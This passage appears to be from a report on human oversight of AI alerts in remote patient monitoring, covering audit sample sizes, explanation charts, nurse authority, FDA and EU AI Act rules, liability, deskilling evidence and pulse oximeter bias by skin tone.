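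An audit of five dismissals a day will usually come too late to help a patient whose alert was wrongly dismissed. Its main use is to measure how often the AI makes this mistake. In this example the true rate is 2%. After 20 days the nurse will have audited 100 dismissals and should expect to find two mistakes, but there is a 13% chance of finding none.

A clean audit therefore needs a margin of error. If *n* randomly chosen dismissals contain no mistakes, the highest error rate *r* that is still plausible at the 95% level comes from

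(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *r* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

To be reasonably sure that the AI wrongly dismisses fewer than 1% of alerts, the service would need to audit about 300 dismissals and find no mistakes. At five a day, that takes 60 days and 30 hours of a nurse's time. Checking the dismissals the AI was least sure about would probably find more patients but would not give a fair estimate of the error rate. The auditor should judge each case before seeing the AI's rating and reasons, because they might sway her.

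None of these reviews covers a patient whose readings raised no alert, such as the woman whose new scale reads too low. Auditing a sample of ordinary readings might also miss her, unless the auditor phoned her.

### Information that does not come from the AI

It is tempting to treat the AI and the nurse as two separate safety checks. If each is wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong only 1% of the time. In general,

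share of wrong outputs that get through = share of outputs that are wrong × share of those that the nurse accepts.

If the nurse accepts 72% of wrong outputs, the minimum for the doctors who reviewed Covid-19 predictions, 7.2% get through instead of 1%.

Clinicians and the AI are likely to make the same mistakes when they use the same data. For instance, the error from the woman's new scale affects her risk score, the SHAP chart and the graph of her weight, so a nurse could check all three without discovering it.

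Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy researcher at Berkeley, told Scientific American that models mostly analyse electronic records, which leave out things like how patients walk or answer questions. A monitoring nurse can pick up some of this, but only by phoning the patient.

The same article describes alerts that were unclear and based on the wrong signs. UC Davis Health, a California hospital system, tried BioButton, a chest sensor that tracks heart rate, temperature and breathing. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative there, said its alerts flagged changes in vital signs without specifics and often led to nothing useful. She also said nurses had heard it could help detect strokes caused by bleeding. Early signs of such a stroke include slurred speech and difficulty waking, which the sensor doesn't measure. The hospital didn't adopt it because its alerts had no clear advantage over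 existing monitoring. Better explanations could have made the alerts less vague, but they couldn't have added signs the sensor doesn't measure.

### Skill

A nurse overseeing AI alerts needs to be able to judge the patient without the AI and to know where that particular AI tends to fail. A nursing qualification covers only the first, and a training session on the AI can cover little more than how to operate it.

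*Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of clinicians, regulators and data scientists brought together by Britain's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, to assess models that predict heart attacks. Group members already knew something about machine learning in healthcare, but the researchers still gave them a short tutorial on reading the results. A monitoring nurse would probably need at least as much instruction.

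On artificial patient data, a neural network had a specificity of 85%, but only 43% of its positive predictions were correct, so specificity alone can be falsely reassuring. The network also did worse than a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees, which shows that a more opaque model is not always more accurate.

In a pilot study that the group assessed, explanations of individual predictions increased clinicians' trust and diagnostic accuracy overall. The group was still concerned about over-reliance, and Alattal and colleagues recommend training for everyone involved.

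Clinicians also need practice rating patients themselves to maintain the skill. If the AI's rating always appears first, a nurse rarely has to rate a patient on her own, and her manager can't tell whether she still could.

### Authority, and a nurse's refusal in Nevada

A nurse can have the information and skill to spot a problem but lack the authority to stop it. Scientific American describes such a case, though it involved a hospital alert rather than remote monitoring. Adam Hart, a nurse for 14 years at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, was helping in the emergency department when an elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's AI system raised a sepsis alert. The charge nurse, who was directing the other nurses, followed protocol and told Hart to start intravenous fluids.

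Hart then saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys could not clear extra fluid, and he warned that it might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give the fluid anyway because of the alert, and Hart refused. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding much fluid. The hospital said it could not comment on a specific case, but that AI "supports, not supersedes" its care teams' judgment.

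This is one nurse's account, and nobody can know what the fluids would have done. The alert may have been correct, since patients on dialysis can get sepsis. Hart objected to the treatment that the protocol attached to the alert, so permission to reject the alert would not have been enough. He needed a way to pause the order that followed. Without one, he had to defy a senior colleague, and the dispute ended when a doctor happened to hear it.

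A monitoring nurse on the phone has no doctor nearby. If she thinks a recommended increase in diuretic would dehydrate a patient, her objection should delay the change until a doctor has reviewed it. The service needs to agree to this in advance.

Nurses may also have authority they don't feel able to use. Jiang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses’ intention*, surveyed 162 triage nurses in nine Shanghai emergency departments. All used the same AI system, and hospital protocols allowed them to override its recommended urgency level. Nurses who felt safer from blame when questioning or overriding the AI had a more favourable attitude towards using it. This link was about as strong as the one between attitude and finding the AI's reasons understandable (standardised coefficients of 0.40 and 0.39).

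But a single survey cannot show what caused those attitudes. It also measured whether nurses wanted to use the AI, not whether they corrected its mistakes, so a department could score well on both feelings and attitudes even if its nurses accepted most of the AI's wrong recommendations.

### When US law treats alert software as a medical device

In the United States, whether software counts as a medical device depends partly on whether a clinician can check the reasons for its output. Congress excluded some decision support from device regulation in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets this exclusion. Unlike the statute, this guidance is not binding. The latest version, dated 29 January 2026 and transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), makes a minor correction to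 the one issued on 6 January.

To escape device regulation, software must meet all four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals or patterns such as continuous glucose readings.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional. The FDA takes this to exclude software that gives a specific directive or replaces the professional's judgment.
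4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends a plain description of the software's purpose, its inputs, and how its developers built and tested it. The output should also include relevant facts about the patient and identify missing or corrupted data. One of the FDA's examples, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, fails this criterion partly because the clinician can't see which key variables influenced the recommendation. A SHAP chart could show those variables.

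However, the FDA considers software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to fail the fourth criterion no matter what it displays, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The agency adds that automation bias increases in urgent situations.

Another example, close to our patient's alert, is software that predicts a heart failure hospitalisation from daily heart rate, oxygen level and blood pressure. It is a device because it gives a specific output or directive and supports time-critical decisions. The FDA also treats software that looks for deterioration in hourly oxygen and heart rate readings as a device. But software that uses the average daily steps of a patient with chronic lung disease to list follow-up options can go unregulated if it explains its basis properly.

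Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA moved the limit on time-critical uses from the third criterion to the fourth, but kept its overall approach and still did not define "time-critical". A developer could not safely assume that a slower alert, such as a prompt to review a patient within 14 days, would fall outside this limit, because the FDA's heart failure example covers predictions of hospitalisation without specifying how far ahead.

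Software that counts as a device can still be sold, but the FDA can require evidence that it is safe and effective, instead of leaving each clinician to check its recommendations.

### What the EU AI Act will require

The EU's AI Act takes a different approach and sets duties for high-risk AI systems. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act with the changes of July 2026 marked. Three of its articles matter most here:

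- Article 13, on transparency, requires providers (usually the makers) to design a system so that those using it can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover matters such as accuracy, known risks and oversight measures.
- Article 14, on human oversight, requires a design that people can oversee effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system.
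- Article 26 requires deployers, such as hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These articles explicitly cover skill and authority but do not mention a minimum time for each review. A nurse with 70 alerts could still argue that "support" includes enough colleagues to share the alerts.

None of the three yet applies to medical devices. AI in a medical device is high-risk under the Act if an independent body has to assess the device, as is probably true of most software that warns of deterioration. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028 as the start date for AI in regulated products, a year later than originally planned. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* confirms that medical devices must comply by then, since only machinery left the high-risk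 regime. The Act lists emergency patient triage systems separately, and the rules for that list start on 2 December 2027, so a service whose software helps decide who gets an ambulance might have to comply by that earlier date.

The European Union's duty to promote AI literacy among staff already applies, but lawmakers have weakened it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) requires providers and deployers to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, whereas before they had to ensure a sufficient level of it. A hospital could probably meet the new requirement without checking what its nurses had learned.

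The rules may change again before 2028. The same regulation lets the Commission limit particular AI Act requirements where product law already gives equivalent protection. A separate proposal to reform medical device law is going through the European Parliament, whose public health committee has largely kept the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*.

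### Whether showing an explanation is enough

An explanation such as a SHAP chart meets only a small part of either set of rules.

| Condition | US exclusion from device rules | EU AI Act | What a SHAP chart adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Software for time-critical decisions does not qualify | No explicit requirement | Nothing, and it takes time to read |
| Independent information | Clinician can review the basis and see missing data | Overseer can notice anomalies | Points to an input to question, but not whether it is right |
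| Skill | Description suits the intended user | Competence and training | Very little |
| Authority | Software does not direct or replace judgment | Overseer can override or stop the system | Nothing |

In the US, it is fairly clear that no explanation would take the software behind our patient's alert out of device regulation, because the FDA regards this kind of prediction as time-critical. In the EU, a chart could help a maker meet Article 13, but Article 14 also requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively.

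Clinicians may also miss errors when a system meets the rules. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, but the doctors in the Covid-19 study accepted most of the wrong predictions even though they knew that some predictions were wrong. The FDA says developers may need usability tests in some cases, but its fourth criterion concerns what the software enables a clinician to review. A developer could supply every recommended description without measuring how many wrong outputs clinicians reject.

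### Who is liable when a clinician follows or overrides an alert

In negligence cases, courts in the United States and Britain broadly ask whether the clinician acted as a competent peer would have, so following or overriding an alert does not by itself settle liability. If most nurses would have phoned the woman, a nurse who raised her diuretic dose because of an alert, without asking any questions, might struggle to defend that decision. The nurse would be in a much stronger position after phoning, learning about the new scale, writing it down and closing the alert, even if the woman later became ill.

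*Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) reports on a British project in which clinicians held mock consultations using prototype AI tools, with actors as patients. Both the clinicians and the actors believed that the clinician would be liable whatever happened. Their belief does not show how courts decide. The project's funder, the MPS Foundation, is linked to an organisation that defends doctors against claims, so it has an interest in the question.

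Lawton and colleagues warn that companies may add a clinician as a final checkpoint and so make her a "liability sink", someone who takes the blame for decisions made by others. The nurse with half an hour to review 70 alerts would be one, because her name is on every decision even though the service chose the software, the threshold and the staffing.

Mansi, Karusala and Riedl (2025), in *Legally-Informed Explainable AI*, write that a doctor who makes the final decision using a hospital's own AI is fully liable for any resulting harm. That is probably too sweeping, because an injured patient can often sue the hospital as well. Mansi et al. also propose that explanations include legal information, such as how accepting or rejecting an output affects a doctor's liability.

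Software makers can be liable too. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, as adopted in 2024, treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets patients claim compensation from the maker without proving negligence, though they must still show that the software was defective and caused them harm.

In the United States, responsibility for generative AI, the technology behind agents such as Sentinel, is under debate. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI medical devices as a consultation, not a rule. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supports judging risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for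 generative AI medical devices* that healthcare providers want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for safety and performance, because the makers are best placed to evaluate their tools. Even if the FDA agreed, that would not settle who pays after an injury, since malpractice claims mostly depend on state law.

Fear of liability can change triage even without a lawsuit. The 5% threshold for phoning implies that missing a patient is 20 times as bad as making a needless call. A nurse who dreads the blame for a miss as much as the harm itself will in effect treat a miss as 40 times as bad, which lowers her threshold to 1 ÷ 41, or about 2.4%. She would then phone patients with a 3% risk, and those calls would delay others on her list. An alert makes this worse, because overriding it leaves a record that she rejected a warning, while a needless call rarely leads to a complaint.

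An explanation could also increase her share of the blame. If the screen showed that a jump in weight accounted for most of the score, a maker could argue that she had everything she needed to question the scale. The argument would be fair if she had six minutes and permission to phone, but much less fair if she had 28 seconds.

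## How alerts and explanations can harm patients, and how to test for it

The fifth premise in the argument for explanations is that a clinician whose judgment changes will take better action for the patient. Researchers could test this directly by giving some nurses live monitoring alerts with explanations and others the same alerts without explanations, then counting admissions and deaths. A PubMed search found no such trial, though a single search can miss one.

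Ferreira and Muller (2026), in *Remote Patient Monitoring in Heart Failure*, found 65 randomised trials of monitoring itself, with roughly 23,000 patients in the trials they could pool. Results are inconsistent for non-invasive monitoring but better for implanted sensors that measure pressure in the lung artery. *Personalized Remote Patient Management in Heart Failure* reports that treatment guided by these sensors, mostly changes in diuretic dose, reduced heart failure admissions in randomised trials.

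Some trials have also tested hospital alerts, but these can show only that an alert helps patients, not that explaining it does. CONCERN, the warning system that uses nurses' records, shortened the average stay by more than half a day and cut the risk of sepsis by 7.5%, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, a non-randomised trial of ward alerts, considered explainability only in a post hoc analysis.

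One reason for the gap is probably the number of patients a trial would need. Suppose half of monitored patients die or return to hospital within six months, as in Tele-HF, and explanations would lower that to 47%. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would need about 4,350 patients in each group, more than five times as many as TIM-HF2. The trial should probably assign explanations to whole teams, because nurses who learn from explanations will remember them when they handle unexplained alerts, and that would require still more patients.

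### Four routes to harm

Without such a trial, the best available approach is to trace how an alert could hurt someone and ask what an explanation would change.

| Route to harm | How an explanation could prevent it | How an explanation could worsen it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed deterioration | Exposes a bad reason behind a low score | Lists reassuring facts that rest on a wrong reading, or makes a correct alert look silly | Documented for wrong AI outputs and biased readings, inferred for explanations |
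| Needless escalation or treatment | Points to the reading that needs checking | Gives a false alert a convincing medical story | Documented in another clinical task, inferred for home monitoring |
| Delay while staff handle other alerts | Helps the nurse close false alerts sooner | Adds reading time to every alert | Staff describe the burden, but harm to patients is inferred |
| Loss of skill | Teaches a new nurse which signs matter | Supplies the reasoning before she has tried | Conflicting for colonoscopy, inferred for monitoring nurses |

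An explanation of one patient's score cannot show that a model ranks patients badly in general. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, cites a sepsis model that hospitals were already using when outside researchers tested it. They measured its area under the curve at 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Routine use had not revealed the problem, and each of the model's scores could have come with a sensible list of reasons.

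A poor explanation can also deprive a patient of the benefit of a correct alert, because a monitoring nurse who finds the reasons absurd may close it. Rahman and colleagues designed their interviews with this risk in mind. However, *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* found two studies in which explanations of wrong advice lowered clinicians' trust in the AI, as good explanations should.

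The clearest example of needless treatment comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible polyps on the screen. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* describes a 39% rise in the removal of hyperplastic polyps, which may mean extra procedures, costs and anxiety without preventing any cancer. But extra treatment isn't always needless. Patients monitored by CONCERN were about 25% more likely to move to intensive care, and they did better overall. Counting escalations therefore can't show harm without also checking what they achieved. A mistaken diuretic increase could plausibly harm a patient at home, but no study described here has measured that harm.

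Explanations take time to read, which can delay care. If reading a SHAP chart takes 17 seconds, 70 charts add about 20 minutes to the nurse's morning, and the last patient on her list waits 20 minutes longer. If a clear explanation lets her close some false alerts four minutes sooner, it has to do so for five alerts a day to make up for the reading time. Filtering alerts could save far more time. Antoun and colleagues cite a system that combined pacemaker alerts with patients' histories and cut the notification workload by 84%, though a filter can also hide a patient who needs help.

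### Whether clinicians lose skill

The evidence on skill comes from colonoscopy because doctors can perform it with the AI switched off and count what they find. In a Polish before-and-after study that Sánchez reviews, doctors found adenomas (growths that can become cancer) in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies before AI came into routine use and 22.4% afterward. Sánchez considers this a signal rather than a demonstrated effect because other things may have changed between the two periods.

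A Norwegian trial reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such fall. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted the procedures in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors in Pedersen and colleagues | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
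|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' gain while using AI was statistically significant. Their rate afterwards still looks higher than before, but the difference nearly vanished after adjustment for the mix of patients (odds ratio 1.03). So using the AI neither improved their later unaided performance much nor worsened it.

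But the trial doesn't rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the odds ratio after AI runs from 0.76 to 1.12. At the lower end, their rate would fall from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large a fall as the Polish one. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did at most 25 colonoscopies in the last phase. The AI also hadn't improved the experienced doctors' results, so they may never have depended on it.

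Training with AI might even help. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on quality measures, but the study was retrospective and included only six doctors. None of these studies varied explanations, and spotting a polyp is very different from judging a weight gain over the phone. To find out whether its nurses are losing skill, a monitoring service would have to ask them occasionally to rate patients without the AI.

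### When the oxygen reading is too high

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger, shines light through it and estimates blood oxygen from how much light the blood absorbs. Skin pigment also absorbs light, and the estimate can be too high in people with darker skin. In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) tested five models that England's health service had given to Covid-19 patients for home monitoring. They compared 11,018 readings from 903 intensive care patients with oxygen measured directly in arterial blood, and measured skin tone with an instrument instead of relying on ethnicity.

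At the same true oxygen level, the clips read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on average for patients with dark skin than for those with light skin. The health service had told patients to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or below, and even this small difference moves many readings above that threshold. When true oxygen was 92% or lower, the clips still read above 94% between 7.6% and 62.2% of the time for patients with dark skin and between 1.2% and 26.9% of the time for those with light skin, depending on the model.

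A simplified example shows how one point can matter so much. Suppose 16% of readings come from patients whose true oxygen level is 92% and the rest from patients at 97%. On average, the clip reads one point too high at 92% and one point too low at 97%, with random scatter (a standard deviation of 2 points). For patients with darker skin, every reading is 1.2 points higher. The service raises an alert when a reading is 94% or below.

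| Hypothetical clip | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|
| Average reading when true oxygen is 92% | 93.0% | 94.2% |
| Low oxygen that raises no alert | 23% | 44% |
| Share of alerts with truly low oxygen | 39% | 55% |
| Overall error (root mean square) | 2.24 points | 2.19 points |

The clip misses almost twice as many patients with darker skin, yet its root mean square error, in the last row, makes it look slightly more accurate for them. This is because its higher readings happen to correct its error at healthy oxygen levels. The current international standard for oximeters uses this measure. Martin and colleagues found that it was insensitive to differences by skin tone, and note that the standard requires readings from only ten people and has no requirement on skin tone.

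Now take a second woman with the same weight gain and heart rate as our patient and the same amount of oxygen in her blood, but darker skin. Her clip reads 94% instead of 93%. Suppose the model treats 94% as normal and takes off 2 points for it. Weight gain then adds only 14 points, because the model no longer sees it together with low oxygen, and her score is

10 + 14 − 2 + 5 − 2 = 25%.

The service raises alerts only for risks above 30%, so she gets none. If a nurse opens her record anyway, the explanation lists her normal oxygen reading as a reason for her lower risk. The explanation is faithful to the model, but it reassures the nurse with a biased reading. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* points out that feature attributions cannot correct biased training data. They cannot correct a biased measurement either.

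The nurse's best protection against a wrong oximeter reading is other information about the patient. Martin and colleagues advise giving trends more weight than single readings, particularly for patients with darker skin, and FDA's *Pulse Oximeters* tells people at home to keep track of how they feel and not to rely on the device alone. Trends are only a partial remedy because all five clips read too high at low oxygen levels and too low at high ones, which would make a real fall look smaller than it was.

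Martin and colleagues' exact rates may not hold at home, because they studied people on ventilators, whose poor circulation may have made the bias worse. But other research links the bias to consequences for patients. *Skin tone corrected pulse oximetry models* cites evidence that patients with darker skin received less supplemental oxygen and were treated later for Covid-19. *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports that in sleep studies, scoring by oxygen level detected roughly 20% fewer breathing events in Black participants than in white ones.

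The FDA advised makers in 2013 to test pulse oximeters on a range of skin tones, but only a quarter of its clearance summaries since 2016 suggest that they did, Sleep Review reports. The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025) proposes more demanding tests, with at least 150 participants and limits on how far the bias may vary with skin tone. Martin and colleagues object that a difference of 1.5 points would still pass, although differences no larger than that produced the missed cases in their study. The guidance was still a draft in June 2026. It does not cover oximeters sold as wellness products, Undark (2025) notes. These are not meant for clinical decisions, but a patient can easily buy one and send in its readings.

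Pulse oximeter makers still advertise the older measure. Pennic (2026) reports in *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* that a new Philips sensor has an error of 1.6% across diverse skin tones. That figure alone cannot show how often the sensor misses low oxygen in patients with darker skin, though the sensor may well be good.

### Testing people and AI together before use

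A service that tests only its software will not learn what nurses do with the output. Morey, Rayo and Woods, whose nursing students did far worse with misleading predictions, propose three rules in AI Frontiers:

1. Test the AI together with the people who will use it.
2. Use a range of difficult cases, including some where the AI does well, some where it struggles and some where it fails, and judge each group separately.
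3. Do not rely on patching the faults that testing reveals. Help people recognise and recover from failures that nobody foresaw.

For home monitoring, the AI could do well by giving our original patient, who has real fluid gain, a score of 40%. Its performance would be mediocre if it scored her at 28%, just below the alert threshold. It would fail if it scored her at 18% because her new scale reads too light, or scored a well patient at 40% because the scale reads too heavy. Nurses would judge such cases without AI, with the score alone, and with the score and explanation. The service would then report nine results, three for each level of AI performance.

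The test could also include deliberately wrong explanations. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* included them to separate the effect of a sound explanation from the effect of having any explanation. Its discussion reports that sound explanations significantly improved clinicians' accuracy, while dose recommendations without explanations did little. This is more favourable than the non-significant gain described earlier, and a study of eight clinicians is too small to settle the question.

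The third rule is the easiest to neglect. If the test reveals the problem with the scale, a developer can make the software flag any new device, but that fix will not help when a patient's grandson steps on the old one. Ohio State University's designers go further in a preliminary principle from an unfinished list. They propose that a machine should show people how its assumptions may not match the real situation, even when it cannot detect the mismatch itself. A weight alert could do this by always stating when the patient first used the scale and which signs of fluid retention the software cannot measure.

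### Checks once alerts are live

Testing beforehand cannot cover everything, so a service also needs to monitor what happens to real patients. In *NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework*, Alqaisi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) recommend that nurses' use of AI be monitored for near misses, overrides and signs of alert fatigue. Ibrahim, Shahrour and colleagues (2026), in *NAIL-G*, another framework for nurses, add the number of AI incident reports each quarter and the time taken to fix a problem. Neither team has tested whether tracking these measures protects patients. Experts' average rating of NAVIGATE‐AI's relevance also fell below the threshold the researchers had set.

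Audits of dismissed alerts and measures of response time can both mislead. Audits should cover alerts dismissed by nurses as well as those dismissed by the AI, and should check how the patients were a week later. Response time should run from when the reading arrives until a nurse speaks to the patient, not until the nurse clicks on the alert. The median response time isn't enough, because it looks excellent even if 66 patients get a call within two hours and four wait until the next day.

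Results by patient group need particular care. In the oximeter example, 55% of alerts for patients with darker skin were real, compared with 39% for other patients. A service that checked only its alerts would conclude that the system worked better for the patients it missed most often. To find the misses, the service has to compare how many patients in each group ended up in hospital without an alert.

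Overrides are the hardest to interpret. Suppose nurses review 100 AI ratings a day and override 20, but six months later they override 15. The drop could have at least two causes.

| | At the start | Later, with a better AI | Later, with less scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong ratings | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Wrong ratings overridden | 12 | 6 | 8 |
| Right ratings overridden | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| Total overrides | 20 | 15 | 15 |
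| Wrong ratings accepted | 8 | 4 | 12 |

The override rate is identical in the last two columns, but three times as many errors get through in one of them. A manager can tell them apart only by having an independent clinician review a random sample of the ratings nurses accepted, as well as those they overrode. This review matters more when a service introduces new explanations, because a fall in overrides may mean that the explanations helped nurses recognise correct ratings or that they led nurses to drop justified objections.

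Incident reports record observations that nobody planned to count, such as a nurse's suspicion that one brand of scale keeps causing trouble. But a low number of reports could mean either that little goes wrong or that nurses are afraid to report problems. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a culture that does not punish honest mistakes may help triage nurses report problems with AI. Reporting also has to be quick. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* calls feedback on AI errors vital for safety, provided it adds little to clinicians' work. There is little research on what happens after a report. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a November 2026 review, found no study that evaluated accountability or redress after an AI error.

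### The cost of testing and the objections to it

A modest test before use might have 24 nurses judge 60 cases each. At two minutes a case, that takes 48 hours of nurses' time, and experts must first choose the cases and agree on the right answers. If the AI is wrong in 20 of the cases, each of the three conditions gets 160 judgments of AI errors. If nurses catch about 40% of errors, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 15 percentage points between two conditions. That calculation assumes the judgments are independent, which they aren't quite. The test could easily fail to detect that an explanation cut the share of errors caught from 40% to 28%.

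Morey and his colleagues concede that their method is slow, expensive and requires expertise, and they are building software to make it easier. They also call testing people and AI together the only reliable way to predict real-world effects. They developed the method they recommend, and their essay does not compare its predictions with what later happened to patients. Nurses who know they are in a test may check more carefully than they would on a busy morning. A developer may also update the model before the results are available.

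The most serious objection is that patients can die while a useful system waits for approval. In the CONCERN trial, the death rate was 0.4 percentage points lower in units that used the system. At that rate, about 20 more patients would die if a hospital with 10,000 admissions a year delayed such a system by six months, although the hospital could not have known this in advance because other warning systems have shown no benefit.

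This objection is much weaker for explanations, because a service can run its alerts from the first day and add explanations to one team's screens at a time, in random order. It could learn something useful with fewer than 8,700 patients. To detect a fall from 40% to 28% in the share of false alerts that nurses reject, it would have to audit about 240 false alerts with explanations and 240 without, or somewhat more because each nurse handles many. The hypothetical service with 59 false alerts a day would produce that many in just over a week. Testing the effect of explanations on falsely low scores would take far longer, because that service misses only about one patient a day and someone has to identify that patient.
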